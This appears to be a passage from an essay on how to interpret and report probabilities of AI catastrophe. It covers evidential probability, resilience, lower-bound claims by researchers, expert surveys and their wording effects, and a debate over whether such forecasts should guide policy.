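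The best estimate does worse than always saying 9 per cent, even though it takes account of the forecaster's doubt about their evidence. When the audit is unsound, the estimate still counts evidence that the forecaster would have only if the audit were sound.

### One number for decisions

The difference between 5.8 and 9 per cent can change whether a precaution is worth taking. Suppose taking a precaution means losing 7 units, but would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would mean losing 100. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 7 per cent. Someone who acts on the best estimate never takes it and has an expected loss of 9 units, while someone who acts on 9 per cent always takes it and loses 7. Someone who managed to follow the evidence would take it only when the audit was unsound, for an expected loss of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4 units.

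This is also the argument for giving a single number. A decision-maker has to compare some probability with the 7 per cent, even without naming a figure. Anyone who declines the precaution acts like someone who thinks catastrophe is less than 7 per cent likely. If the decision is simply whether to take the precaution now, then under expected utility theory only the probability of catastrophe matters, and doubts about that probability make no further difference.

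Those doubts can matter when there is time to learn more. Suppose the precaution costs 15 units, so that it isn't worth taking at 9 per cent. A second team offers to establish whether the audit was sound. It has a 20 per cent chance of finding the audit unsound, in which case the precaution would save 25 − 15 = 10 units on average. The team's work is therefore worth up to 0.2 × 10 = 2 units. It would be worth nothing to a forecaster who also said 9 per cent but knew of no investigation that would change this figure.

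The second forecaster's figure is more resilient, meaning that new evidence would move it less. Resilience is different from certainty about what one's evidence supports. A cautious forecaster who counts only the audit's report as evidence can know that this evidence supports exactly 9 per cent, but the figure will still change to 5 or 25 per cent if they learn whether the audit was sound. Someone might also have all the evidence they will ever get and still be unsure what it supports.

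Imprecise credence is different again. Someone has an imprecise credence if only a range of values can describe their confidence. Dorst uses exact probabilities as a simplification, and says that people can be unsure which opinion is rational however we represent opinions.

A published range such as "5 to 9 per cent" could mean that the forecaster cannot tell which number their evidence supports, that their confidence has no exact value, or that they expect new evidence to move it within those limits. Forecasters should say which they mean. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Bates, gives a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and adds that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. The spread here comes from uncertainty about the inputs to a calculation, so readers should not treat it as a distribution over the probabilities that Bates's evidence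 might support.

### What a forecaster may assert

Williamson holds that one should assert only what one knows. If the audit is sound, the forecaster knows that their evidence supports 5 per cent and may say so. If the audit is unsound, they know only that their evidence supports either 5 or 9 per cent. They may then say "between 5 and 9 per cent", but not "9 per cent", even though their evidence does support 9 per cent.

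When positive access fails, even a range can be hard to assert with confidence. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports 10 per cent, and they can tell what it supports only to within two percentage points. They know that the figure is between 8 and 12 per cent, so they may assert that. But if only whole percentages are possible and all five in that range are equally likely, the probability that they know the figure is in that range is only 1/5, as with the observer of the unmarked clock. They do know that they know it is between 6 and 14 per cent. It seems reasonable to state a range wide enough that the forecaster probably knows the figure is within it, without requiring further layers of knowledge.

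AI researchers who speak publicly often give a lower bound. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind believes there is at least a 10 per cent chance that AI could lead to extinction. A lower bound is easier to know than an exact figure, but it can still be too high. If the evidence supports a probability of only 3 per cent, both statements are false as claims about what the evidence supports.

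International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain* quotes an interview in which the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", but that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". These remarks are consistent, because one can know that a figure is reasonable without knowing that it is correct. In a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 researchers and experts, described in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, one group went further and answered that too little is known to make an estimate. Three mathematics professors put the risk by 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent.

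People who say "10 per cent" may only be expressing their own confidence, not making a claim about their evidence. They would then need to know only how confident they are, which is usually easier. That is a natural reading of a casual remark, but people who consult a forecaster generally want to know what the evidence supports, and they care about the forecaster's confidence mainly as a guide to that.

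### How far a forecaster at 10 per cent can doubt the figure

Forecasters sometimes add that their number is probably too low or too high. Dorst's Trust principle, if it holds, limits how much they can rationally doubt their number. By the *s·t* bound, someone whose evidence supports 10 per cent can be at most 50 per cent confident that it supports 20 per cent or more, and at most 20 per cent confident that it supports 50 per cent or more. So they can't rationally say "10 per cent, but my evidence probably supports at least 30".

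There is much more room for doubt in the other direction. Applied to the claim that there will be no catastrophe, which has a probability of 90 per cent, the same bound allows the forecaster to be up to 91 per cent confident that their evidence supports catastrophe to at most 1 per cent. But if they were 90 per cent confident of this, they would have to be at least 91 per cent confident of catastrophe on the supposition that their evidence supports it to more than 1 per cent, and few forecasters hold that combination of views.

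These limits do not hold if Trust fails, as it does for a forecaster who relies on two independent audits, each with a 0.8 chance of being sound. Suppose that neither is. The forecaster's evidence makes it 64 per cent probable that both are sound, but 96 per cent probable that the evidence supports that claim to at least 80 per cent. Under Trust, the claim should have a probability of at least 0.96 × 0.8, or about 77 per cent. Dorst would probably reject this description of the evidence, as he does with the two paintings. Someone who accepts the description cannot use the bound to criticise a forecaster's doubts.

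### What surveys have asked

Large surveys provide most of the figures that people quote, but they ask about different events and elicit different quantities.

| Respondents | Event | Median answer | What the question elicits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no date | 10% | The respondent's own confidence |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | Two parts of a conditional report |
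| AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% for experts, 0.38% for superforecasters | The respondent's own forecast, with rewards for predicting other people's |

The first row is from the fourth round of a survey by the research group AI Impacts, published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10 per cent responded. It analysed 1,580 responses after excluding people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

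Respondents to the general question estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording and the 2023 results, a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent from 1,321 respondents. The median had doubled by the end of 2024, but the mean had risen only to 18.3 per cent, so the change in the median exaggerates how far opinion moved. If respondents match their confidence to their evidence, these answers are evidential probabilities, but the question does not distinguish confidence from evidential probability.

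The most recent figures come from the ninth survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant, the median expert gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 1 per cent by 2050. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, these rise to 1 and 5 per cent. The survey's definition of catastrophe leaves out a permanent loss of human control in which few people die. A reader who is unsure which scenario will happen also needs to know how likely each is, and how likely a catastrophe would be if progress were somewhere in between.

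The stated probability depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. The same experts gave a median probability of 62 per cent to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but $100 billion of damage also counted as catastrophic there. The 2030 estimates assume that organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks. The full study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that its 272 experts have no established record of accurate forecasting.

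The third row comes from a five-month tournament, described by Hadshar, in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 89 experts worked through several rounds of discussion. Since nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to reward it, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting the forecasts of others. This may encourage careful work, but a forecaster who thinks the other participants are mistaken has a reason to report something other than their own opinion.

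None of these questions asks for a best estimate of the probability that the evidence supports, or for a distribution over that probability. The spread of answers doesn't provide such a distribution either. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 26 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 25 per cent, but this doesn't make it 26 per cent probable that the evidence supports a figure that high. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement among experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. That uncertainty is mainly about what will happen, not about what the evidence supports.

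The wording of a question can change the answers by more than the gap between 5.8 and 9 per cent. The 2022 AI Impacts survey found a median of 5 per cent for extinction from AI in general and 10 per cent for extinction because humans fail to control AI (Grace 2022). The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, and Grace suggests the median may lie close to the divide between those who say 5 and those who say 10.

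In the 2024 round, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they did not expect an even chance that every occupation could be automated until 2098. The way a question is asked affects the general public's answers even more. The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed the public, whose median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million with another. The versions differed in whether they asked for percentages or odds and in the example probabilities they showed, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

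Other comparisons are harder to interpret. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk chose from ranges of probability instead of writing a number, and the median answer was the 40 to 60 per cent range. But these people had chosen to attend, and their question differed in other ways from the one researchers were asked. A survey's framing may also affect who answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part in the 2023 survey because many of its questions assumed the perspective of people worried about existential risk.

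### Whether the numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction from AI. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes those people a justification, and that nobody can justify a particular probability of extinction from AI. They accept that people may assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to using such forecasts in research or private decisions.

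An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from accidents among similar drivers, but no past events are similar enough to extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining a physical theory with records of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves forecasters' judgements, which vary enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times smaller.

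A good record on other questions doesn't settle whom to believe about AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with squared error. By the same formula, detecting a forecaster who never went below 10 per cent would take only about ten thousand forecasts with the logarithmic score. So the argument is stronger against a claim that the risk is 1 per cent rather than one in a million than against a claim that it is 10 per cent rather than 1 per cent. But even ten thousand forecasts about elections would show little about how well someone judges the risk from AI.

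They also say that, under common scoring rules, a forecaster with a range of estimates does best by reporting the mean. This is not always true when the estimates are of what the forecaster's own evidence supports. After the unsound audit, the forecaster's mean estimate is 5.8 per cent, but on their evidence 9 per cent has the lowest expected squared error.

A reader who commented on the essay objects that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the commenter asks whether policies should also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with those who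 want to restrict people's freedom. This is a political principle that does not follow from the unreliability of forecasts. Someone could equally hold that the burden lies with those who build a technology that may be dangerous.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities because they let people see who predicts AI progress accurately and can complement other tools such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this for milestones such as benchmark results, which they think people can usefully forecast. The dispute is over whether skill at forecasting milestones is any evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophe.

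Another commenter points out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which they can't learn from a single probability of doom. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an impact assuming nobody tries to prevent it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. The commenter concludes that probabilities are useless here, but a conditional report can state the probability of catastrophe with and without a particular policy. In the earlier example, the precaution that cost 7 units was worth taking at 9 per cent because it was certain to work. If it only lowered the probability from 9 to 4.5 per cent, it would save 4.5 units on average, so it would not be worth taking.
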